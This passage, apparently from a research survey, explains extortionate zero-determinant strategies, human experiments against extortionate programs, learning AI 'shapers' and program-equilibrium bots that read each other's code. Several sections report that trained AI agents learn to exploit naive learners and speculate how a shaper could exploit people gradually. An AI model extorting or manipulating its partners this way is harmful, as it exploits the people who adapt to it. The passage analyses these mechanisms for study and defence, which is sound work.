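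Neither experiment shows much yet about how today's much larger models would shape one another in ordinary use. In the ShapeLLM experiment, players chose between two single-word actions and could not talk, and the shaper's partner updated its weights after every 20 rounds. A deployed model whose weights stay fixed can adapt only to what is in its context, so a shaper has fewer ways to influence it. Garcia Segura and colleagues see the risk as greatest for models that keep training on data from their own interactions, because a stranger with no access to such a model could still influence what it learns.

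## Extortion, and what shaping does to people who adapt

Several of the shapers trained against naive learners ended up taking most of the gain from their partner's cooperation. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes fixed strategies that can do this without learning. They look back only one round and still force an unfair split on any partner.

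### How a fixed strategy forces an unfair split

Mutual defection pays each player 1 per round. Call whatever a player averages above that its surplus. An extortion strategy forces the two surpluses into a fixed ratio χ (the Greek letter chi), which is greater than 1:

(own score − 1) = χ × (partner's score − 1).

With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson called the wider family zero-determinant strategies because they found them by setting a determinant (a number calculated from a matrix) to zero. Every strategy in the family forces a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores.

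The table gives their example for χ = 3. A round's "imbalance" is (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1), which measures how far the round departs from the three-to-one split.

| Last round | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Imbalance | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
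| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities follow from the imbalances. An extortioner that has just cooperated does so again with probability 1 plus 1/26 of the imbalance, so after mutual cooperation the probability is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. If it has just defected, the probability is 1/26 of the imbalance. Each round therefore changes the extortioner's cooperation by 1/26 of the imbalance on average. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because its rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The imbalance must then average zero too, which is the three-to-one relation. This holds however the partner chooses its moves, so the partner cannot escape the relation by playing cleverly. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives the partner no advantage.

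Suppose the partner always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. Only the first and third rows of the table now matter, so

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c),

which gives c = 7/11. The extortioner averages (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The partner gets 3 in the rounds where both cooperate and nothing in the others, which averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, in the ratio of three to one.

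A partner that cooperates at random in half the rounds gets 1.52, and the extortioner gets 2.56. If the partner never cooperates, both get 1. The partner's score is therefore highest when it cooperates fully, even though the extortioner gains three times as much from that cooperation.

Setting χ = 1 makes the split equal, as tit for tat does. At χ = 10, a fully cooperative partner gets 1.31 and the extortioner 4.13. As χ grows without limit, the scores approach 1 and 4.33 and the partner's reason to cooperate disappears, so an extortioner has to leave its partner some gain from cooperating.

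It also cannot push the partner below the payoff from mutual defection. The fixed ratio gives the two players' surpluses the same sign, and they cannot both be negative because the two payoffs in any round add up to at least 2. A shaper that keeps changing its policy does not have this limit, so DUOS could hold a naive learner to 0.90 per round.

Extortion depends on players giving enough weight to future payoffs. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) gives a formula for the minimum discount factor, which is 1/2 with the payoffs used here. Cooperation between two players who use grim trigger has the same threshold.

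Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's score at any value from 1 to 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the four outcomes in the table holds the partner to an average of exactly 2. If the partner always cooperates, this player cooperates in two-thirds of the rounds, and the partner gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. If the partner always defects, the player cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and the partner gets 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) derives the minimum chance of another round that these strategies need, which is again 1/2 here.

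Press and Dyson pointed out that a player could vary the target score it sets for its partner over time. By tying that score to some arbitrary feature of the partner's last thousand moves, the player could reward behaviour unrelated to cooperation. This form of opponent shaping assumes nothing about how the partner learns except that the partner seeks higher payoffs.

### Why an adaptive partner gives in

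Suppose both players have been defecting for some time, and the partner of the χ = 3 extortioner cooperates once before going back to defection. The partner loses 1 straight away. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26. If it does, it cooperates for two rounds on average, because it has an even chance of stopping after each one. The partner gets 5 instead of 1 in each of those rounds, so its expected gain is (7/26) × 2 × 4, or about 2.15. After subtracting the initial loss, the partner is about 1.15 better off on average, and the extortioner is about 3.46 better off.

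A partner that adjusts its behaviour towards higher payoffs will therefore start to cooperate. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, such a partner kept adjusting until it cooperated fully, and the final scores were 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. Miyagawa and colleagues later proved that, in games with discounting, a partner that changes its strategy in any way that raises its payoff, and stops only when no change helps, ends up cooperating in every round, whatever strategy it started with. The proof requires conditions on the payoffs that the standard game meets.

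Press and Dyson called this kind of partner "evolutionary" and contrasted it with one that has a theory of mind, which considers that the extortioner might change its strategy in response. For a partner with a theory of mind, the game resembles an ultimatum, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with less. Refusing to cooperate lowers the partner's score now, but it lowers the extortioner's more and may persuade it to settle for a fairer ratio. Refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention.

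### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

Two fixed extortioners do badly together. Each forces its own surplus to be three times the other's, and both can do this only if both surpluses are zero. In practice, once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for preferring fair strategies to extortionate ones.

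Extortioners that learn may do better. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on a three-step explanation by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues of why shapers come to cooperate with each other.

1. The best reply to a naive learner is extortion. The shaper teaches the learner to cooperate and then exploits its cooperation.
2. When two agents that can extort meet, each one's attempts to shape the other push both towards cooperation.
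3. Training therefore needs both kinds of partner. Naive learners give an agent a reason to extort instead of simply defecting, and other shapers turn extortion into cooperation.

The second step seems to conflict with the result for fixed extortioners, but the arithmetic of extortion suggests how both can be true. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, a player keeps a quarter of any joint surplus. Two extortioners stuck in mutual defection have no surplus, so if one begins to cooperate occasionally after a round of mutual defection, it gains a quarter of the surplus this creates. A fixed strategy cannot change in this way, but a learner can, and it then stops being a strict extortioner. This shows only that the first move towards cooperation benefits the learner. Experiments are needed to show whether two learners continue to full cooperation.

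Weis and colleagues trained small neural networks on Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had.

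Each agent in this arrangement learns in two ways. Within a game, it adapts to its partner without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. This makes it somewhat like a naive learner, except that it learns over a few rounds instead of many games. Between games, ordinary reinforcement learning changes its weights, and through this slower process it can learn to exploit the way other agents adapt within a game. Neither process requires the formula for how the partner learns that LOLA depends on.

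In experiments by Weis and colleagues with ten random starting points, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods. They ended up defecting when the researchers changed the set-up so that they trained only against other learners. They also ended up defecting when they still met both learners and fixed strategies but knew from the start which they faced (and, for a fixed strategy, its exact probabilities). An agent with this information has no need to adapt during the game, so other agents presumably have nothing to shape.

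To examine the steps separately, the researchers first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy and switch to the best reply within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned extortion. With one training method, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned through mutual cooperation. With the other, it earned only about 0.9, taking a larger share of a smaller total.

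Finally, the researchers trained pairs of these extortioners against each other, and the pairs moved towards cooperation, but with the more standard of the two methods, some later fell back into mutual defection. The experiment supports the three-step account for small networks in one simple game, but it does not show that the resulting cooperation is always stable.

The frozen agent in the middle of this experiment is the most relevant player for people. It adapted sensibly to every partner it met but had never learned to influence one, and was exploited by the agent trained against it. The mechanism gives an agent no reason to value fairness in itself. A shaper cooperates with another shaper because the other pushes back, and the same training would lead it to exploit anyone who adapts without pushing back. Cooperating unconditionally doesn't protect a player either. Partway through training,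 the agents were already defecting heavily against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate as tit for tat does.

### Whether people give in

A person facing an extortioner could give in, like the evolutionary partner in Press and Dyson's theory, who learns that cooperating raises their own score, or could refuse, like a partner who rejects an ultimatum. People have done both in laboratory experiments.

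Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German students play 60 rounds against computer programs, without telling them whether they faced a program or a person. The payoffs were the standard ones, at ten cents a point. Two of the programs were extortionate, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5, and the other two were "generous". Like extortion, a generous strategy rewards the partner for cooperating, but when the scores fall short of the 3 each from mutual cooperation, the generous player bears most of the shortfall.

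Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs. The extortioners averaged 1.92 (with χ = 3) and 2.08 points per round, while the generous programs averaged 2.35 and 2.37. People cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds with extortioners, compared with 67.7 per cent with generous programs. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with only one of the 30 people facing a generous program.

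Money does not explain the difference, because people had more to gain from cooperating with the extortioner. A person who always cooperated could expect 0.91 more per round than one who always defected when playing the stronger extortioner, but only 0.77 more when playing the stronger generous program. According to Hilbe and colleagues, people who resisted the stronger extortioner by cutting cooperation ten percentage points lost 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents.

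Some people may have meant this as punishment, since more than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Others may have just reciprocated, which would have the same effect on the extortioner. Across all four programs, people cooperated in 81.1 per cent of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0 per cent after it had defected. An extortioner defects often, so someone who reciprocates will also defect often and may never find out that steady cooperation earns more.

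A Chinese experiment then produced the opposite result. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), Xu, Zhou and colleagues told 64 students that their partner was a computer program and had them play at least 500 rounds. Half of them faced an extortioner with χ = 3, and half faced the stronger generous program from the German study. The extortioner averaged 2.94 per round and its human partners 1.70. The generous program averaged 2.26 and its partners 2.75.

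People cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, 68 per cent with the extortioner and 65 per cent with the generous program. With the extortioner, their cooperation rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In half of the pairings, the extortioner averaged more than 3, which is more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

The two experiments differed in length, location and what the students knew. The published version of the Chinese study, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), added 192 students so that the researchers could vary length and knowledge separately. The table shows which program earned more in each condition.

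| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **People did not know the partner was a program** | Generous | Generous |
| **People knew** | No clear difference | Extortionate |

Wang and colleagues reproduced the German result in the shorter game with students who did not know that the extortioner was a program, so nationality is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. Extra time alone did not make people give in. Over 500 rounds, students who did not know they faced a program cooperated with it less and less. Extortion won only when people both knew they faced a program and had plenty of time to learn how it behaved.

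A person needs many rounds to notice the benefit of cooperating with an extortioner. Whatever happened in the previous round, a person does better in the next one by defecting. The benefit of cooperating comes later, through its effect on the extortioner's next moves, and that effect is hard to notice because those moves are partly random.

There are at least two possible explanations for the effect of knowing that the opponent is a program. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. In their preprint, students who knew they faced a program cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds after the extortioner had defected, a forgiving response. The other explanation comes from Press and Dyson's comparison of extortion to an ultimatum. Refusing to cooperate makes sense if it might change the partner's behaviour, but students who knew they were playing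 a fixed program had no reason to expect it to change.

These explanations lead to different predictions about an AI agent that people know can learn. If people care less about fairness with machines, they should give in to such an agent too. If they gave in because resistance was useless, they should resist an agent that might respond. The experiments cannot settle this, because every program in them followed fixed rules. Other experiments have found a machine penalty, so the result does not mean that people are generally more cooperative with machines.

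The stakes also matter, at least for the extortioner. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 German students for 49 rounds. Fifteen pairs played the ordinary game. In 18 pairs, one player chosen at random could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of the partner, and in another 18, either player could. The bonus was large, since two players who cooperated in every round would each earn only €14.70 from the game itself.

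Cooperation averaged 55 per cent without the bonus and 35 per cent in both bonus conditions. Some players competing for the bonus behaved much like extortioners, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners defected in protest. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than generous players did in the ordinary game, so their behaviour was profitable only because of the bonus. Becks and Milinski identified these players after the fact, partly by whether they had finished ahead, and acknowledged that the players' behaviour was not strictly extortion. The difference in average cooperation is therefore firmer evidence than the classification of some players as extortion-like.

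An AI agent could face a similar incentive if its developer rewarded it for doing better than its partner instead of for its own payoff. Such a reward would give a shaper reason to keep trying to extort people even when their resistance made extortion unprofitable in the game itself. DUOS exploited naive learners even without such a reward.

Extortion between people also seems to depend on whether the victim can resist. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, one player in each group had more power than the others. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, whereas both earned 22.1 when the powerful player did not extort. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found that people try to extort each other but succeed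 only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

Being able to leave the game would probably help people who face extortioners. Wang and colleagues argue that under the conditions where the extortioner won, people can avoid being exploited only if they can quit. Becks and Milinski asked players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous players in the ordinary game an average score of 2.0, while they gave the extortion-like players who alone could win the bonus 5.1. People would probably avoid extortioners if they could choose their partners, but in a mixed population they often cannot.

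People are only partly like naive learners. When they do not know that their partner is a program, most defect in the round after it defects. The naive learners that M-FOS exploited changed too slowly to do this. Quick retaliation would reduce what a shaper gains by building up a person's trust and then suddenly betraying it. But the students who knew they were facing a program were slow to retaliate, and they cooperated more as the game continued.

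A trained shaper might do better against people than the fixed programs did. It could withdraw its cooperation gradually, as the shaper in the ShapeLLM experiment did with another language model, and ease off whenever a particular person began to resist. It also would not be bound by the fixed ratio that guarantees an extortioner's partner at least the payoff from mutual defection. But this is an inference from simulated learners and fixed programs, and people might notice such a pattern sooner than they notice a fixed extortioner's slight bias.

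### Strategies that enforce equal payoffs

Forcing a relation between two players' scores can also serve fairness. McAvoy and colleagues designed a learning agent, which they call an enforcer, that tries to find a strategy giving both players the same payoff whatever the partner does. If it succeeds, a selfish partner can raise its own score only by raising the enforcer's equally, and its best option is to cooperate.

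Tit for tat shows how this works. If the partner defects while the tit-for-tat player cooperates, the partner gets 5 more in that round. Tit for tat defects in the next round, and if the partner then cooperates, the difference reverses and the scores are level again. If the partner keeps defecting, both get 1 per round, so the gap stays at 5 and becomes negligible in the average over a long game.

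In more complicated games, how to correct a difference may be far from obvious. McAvoy and colleagues proved that a condition linking one round to the next guarantees a chosen straight-line relation between the players' long-run payoffs. The enforcer learns both a strategy and an estimate of how much each of its actions adds to the difference it still has to correct. After each round, it adjusts both to come closer to meeting the condition. It can do this without trying to earn a high score or knowing how its partner learns.

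The researchers tested the enforcer on the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 99 per cent chance of another round. They trained it against 100 random, fixed strategies in succession. The enforcer started with a random strategy that a selfish partner could easily exploit. By the end, its strategy resembled tit for tat, and the two players' possible payoffs lay close to a line from 1 each to 3 each. The strategy would have the same effect on partners the enforcer had never met, including ones with a longer memory.

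The method also worked in games whose payoffs change from round to round. In one of these, the players met in a Prisoner's Dilemma only occasionally and earned nothing in between. McAvoy and colleagues paired the enforcer with a selfish learner in 100 runs, and on average both players' scores rose. In some runs the scores stayed low because the selfish learner did not learn to cooperate, even though the enforcer had aligned the two players' interests. Setting the right incentives does not ensure that the partner will discover them, as the slow learning of the Chinese students also suggests.

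An equal-payoff strategy passes the first two tests for mixed populations. A partner who always defects gets about 1 per round, the same as the enforcer, so exploiting the enforcer is not worthwhile. A person who cooperates gets 3, the same as from a plain reciprocator. Unlike DUOS or SHAPER, the enforcer does not become more exploitative when its partner is slow to learn. But McAvoy and colleagues tested the strategy only against simulated partners. People can also disagree about whether equal payoffs are fair when their needs or contributions differ.

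The enforcer's owner may also ask how much payoff it gives up by playing fair. A rough comparison with the experiments can assume that a person cooperates with tit for tat at a steady rate q, regardless of what happened in the previous round. Tit for tat then cooperates at the same rate, and each player averages 1 + 3q − q².

In the German experiment, the extortioner with χ = 3 earned 1.92 per round. Tit for tat would match that if people cooperated in about 35 per cent of rounds, which is roughly how often they cooperated even with extortioners. An owner would therefore gain little from extortion in short games with people who do not know they face a program. In the 500-round game with people who did know, the extortioner earned 2.94, and tit for tat would match that only if people cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds.

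In long games with people who know they face a machine, tit for tat would need people to cooperate about 95 per cent of the time to earn as much as extortion. People in that condition cooperated only 65 to 68 per cent of the time with the extortionate and generous programs, but tit for tat gives them a much stronger reason to cooperate. Someone who always cooperates with it gets 2 more per round than someone who always defects, compared with 0.91 more against the extortioner and 0.77 more against the generous program. If this stronger incentive does not raise cooperation to about 95 per cent, an owner who cares only about profit would do better with extortion in these games.

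## Program equilibrium: agents that read each other's code

Tit for tat, extortion and equal-payoff strategies all respond to what a partner has done, so they need many rounds. A program that can read its partner's code can respond to what the partner is about to do, which makes cooperation possible even in a game played only once.

### The program game

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a last $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units. If both give locally, each gets 30,000. If one gives locally while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither fund will have money left for a later round.

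Suppose open-source AI systems run both funds. If each system tried to predict the other's choice and make the best response, both would defect, because defecting is the best response to either choice. The predictions would also be circular, since each system would be predicting a system that was trying to predict it.

A program game avoids this by treating the designers as the players. Each designer submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The designers then get the payoffs for that pair of moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, a pair of programs where neither designer could do better by submitting a different one.

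Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates in this setting. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the idea in 1998, and Moshe Tennenholtz named it program equilibrium in 2004. A program that never finished running would leave the game without a result, so Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allowed general programs and reduced the payoffs according to how long the programs ran.

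### CliqueBot and the folk theorem

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its partner's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The table shows the program game when designers can also submit CooperateBot, which always cooperates, or DefectBot, which always defects.

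| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two designers who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the partner's CliqueBot defects. The one who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, which is at least 2 less than before, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Neither designer can get the 5 that a player in the ordinary game gets by defecting against a cooperator, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back.

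Tennenholtz showed that the same device supports many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states his folk theorem, which says that a program equilibrium can give the players particular expected payoffs if and only if they could produce those payoffs by choosing independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold them to. To reach such an outcome, both designers submit the same text, which contains instructions for each player. If the partner's text differs, the program plays the move that punishes the partner most.

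In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this punishment is defection. The text could, for example, have one program always cooperate and the other cooperate with probability one half. The expected payoffs are 1.5 and 4, the same unequal split that patient players can sustain in the repeated game. Reading code removes the need for repetition but leaves just as many equilibria to choose from.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of adding a comment to one copy. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts now differ, so the two copies defect on each other and get 1 each instead of 3. Translating one copy into another programming language has the same effect.

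If n equally common versions of CliqueBot meet at random, their average payoff is 1 + 2/n, or only 1.2 with ten versions. Barasz and colleagues compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of approved texts, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones belong on it. This matters for the charitable funds, whose programs would differ for the innocent reason that the funds support different causes.

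### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what its partner does, regardless of how the partner's code is written. Running the partner's code is risky, because two programs that each run the other first will never finish. Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that instead looks for a proof that its partner cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

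FairBot searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols that can be encoded as numbers, so a claim about what a program outputs becomes a claim about numbers. Every line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a computer can check this. FairBot works through possible proofs one by one.

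If the formal system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects, so no partner can exploit it.

The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second does, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first does, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members a version of this question. After a few minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

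They cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

A sound system cannot prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every S. This result sounds too good to be true because one might expect that it can. If S is the false statement 0 = 1, for example, proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system contains no contradiction, and Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about itself. Löb's theorem generalises this by showing that the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can prove S.

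Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would eventually find a proof that its partner cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so S would be true. This follows from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove S. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

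The argument behind Löb's theorem shows what happens to the endless chain. It uses a sentence P that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods make possible: "If P has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose P has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that P has a proof. Combining this with P gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.
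3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if P has a proof, then both programs cooperate. This is exactly what P states, so P now has a proof.
4. By steps 1 and 2 again, both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to move first. The self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of "I prove that you prove that I prove" with a few lines of proof.

Defection is not self-fulfilling in the way cooperation is. A proof that both FairBots defect would not make either of them defect, because each searches only for a proof that the other cooperates.

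The two programs don't need to be identical, either. Barasz and colleagues also gave the argument for two separately written FairBots. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do, and Löb's theorem applies again. The programs can be written in different languages and use somewhat different formal systems.

### What changes when proofs have a maximum length

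FairBot might search forever, so nobody could run it as described. In a 2019 logic journal article, Critch limited each proof to k characters. The limited version defects unless it finds a proof within that limit that its partner will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

With the limit, step 1 might fail, because it turns a proof of P into a longer proof of something else, which might not fit within k characters. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem solves this problem for large k. In the simplest case, suppose the system can prove that, for every k, a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the statement is true for every k above some threshold.

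The proof works because even a large number takes few symbols to write. A limit of a billion needs only 30 binary digits, so the proof that two DupocBots cooperate grows far more slowly than the space allowed for it.

Critch extended the result to any two programs that meet a fairness condition. Roughly, each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its partner cooperates, within a limit on proof length that is higher for longer partner programs. Two such programs cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if their code and limits differ, whereas CliqueBot requires its partner's code to be identical to its own.

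The theorem gives no figure for the threshold, and *Math for AI safety* lists finding one as an open problem. Below the threshold, DupocBot fails safely. With a limit of ten characters, it could prove nothing and would defect against everyone. With the same limit, its mirror image, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates even with DefectBot.

The result holds even without certainty about the partner's move. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. When two of these agents play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent.

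### How DupocBot treats different partners

The table assumes a large proof limit. Its last column shows what DefectBot would earn against the same partner.

| Partner | DupocBot | Partner's move | Payoffs (DupocBot, partner) | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 5 |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 1 |
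| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1 |
| CupodBot | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 1 |

CooperateBot's code outputs "cooperate" whatever its input, so there is a short proof that it cooperates. DupocBot can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, because the claim is false and a sound system has no proof of a false claim, of any length. CliqueBot defects against DupocBot because their code differs, so DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

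No partner can get 5 from DupocBot, since that would require DupocBot to cooperate with a defector. The most a partner can get is 3, by cooperating in a way that DupocBot can prove. Two DupocBots are therefore in a program equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues considered it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which would cooperate regardless. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its partner defects against DefectBot before it will cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 5.

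Critch and colleagues suggest that programs like PrudentBot could benefit the population by driving out unconditional cooperators, which would leave DefectBot with fewer victims. But DupocBot does better on the second test of trust, that an agent should treat a partner no worse than a plain reciprocator would. An unconditional cooperator gets 3 against DupocBot, the same as in each round against tit for tat, but 0 against PrudentBot.

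Two CupodBots with a large proof-search limit defect on each other, even though CupodBot seems kinder than DupocBot because it never defects on a partner that cooperates. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that they do. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to become transparent to one another should first switch from CupodBot's rule to DupocBot's.

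### Machine-checked results

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Symmetry alone does not prove it either. The symmetry argument is that mirror-image programs should make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates when its opponent defects, so DupocBot must be the one that defects. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so a proof about one program might have no counterpart of the same length about the other.

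Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, repaired the argument by specifying a suitable proof system. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other 1, without saying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

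DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects. If both found proofs, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting both proofs. So neither finds one, and each program makes its default move. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. In this proof system, the result holds for every k.

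DupocBot defects on CupodBot even though CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot cooperates only because its search finds no proof that DupocBot will defect, and DupocBot cannot prove within its limit that this search will fail. To get 3 from DupocBot, a partner has to cooperate in a way that DupocBot can verify. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards designers for writing programs that others can understand. It also penalises partners that would cooperate but are difficult to analyse.

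Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier work. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects", and had given its cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example. But with a large enough proof-search limit, the program defects against everyone. Proving the "if" statement would make the program defect, and if it defects, the statement is true whatever the partner does, because the program isn't cooperating. A proof would therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists.

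Specialists can go wrong on an easy example, which is a good reason to have a computer check the reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a programming language whose small core verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation took about two months and contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. The results depend on ten definitions, besides Lean and an existing library of logic. Duclaux and colleagues also proved a bound on the work needed to check proofs inside the system, where Critch had relied on an assumption.

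The outcome is still unknown for some pairs of programs. It depends on whether one program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails. This is related to an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no contradiction shorter than a given length.

PrudentBot, one of the programs affected, cooperates with copies of itself when its proof search has no limit. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limit, but whether two of these cooperate depends on whether certain proofs about failed searches fit within that limit. DupocBot's cooperation with other DupocBots does not depend on this condition.

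### Can a program prove anything about a neural network?

The partner programs in these theorems are a few lines long. Today's AI agents run on large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about what such a network will do may be difficult or impossible. Without a proof, DupocBot would defect against a cooperative network, just as it does against CupodBot.

Analysing a partner's code has proved hard even with ordinary programs. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament gave each program its opponent's source code, but program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored the code. A successor tournament let entrants safely simulate their opponents instead. Cooper and colleagues also favour simulation, partly because it works on programs that nobody can interpret.

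Part of the difficulty is the time it takes to search for a proof, which has a good solution. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that their theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs start with the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second.

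A partner could presumably also supply a proof about itself, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. AI systems can now write such proofs for small programs, as the Lean project shows. None of this helps if a network's behaviour has no proof of manageable length.

A more practical reply is to have the language model submit a short program to play in its place, so that the partner has to prove something only about that program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* found that models playing this way wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. For the charitable funds, the submitted program would have to control the donation directly. If the model could still redirect the money afterwards, a proof about the program would not guarantee the donation.

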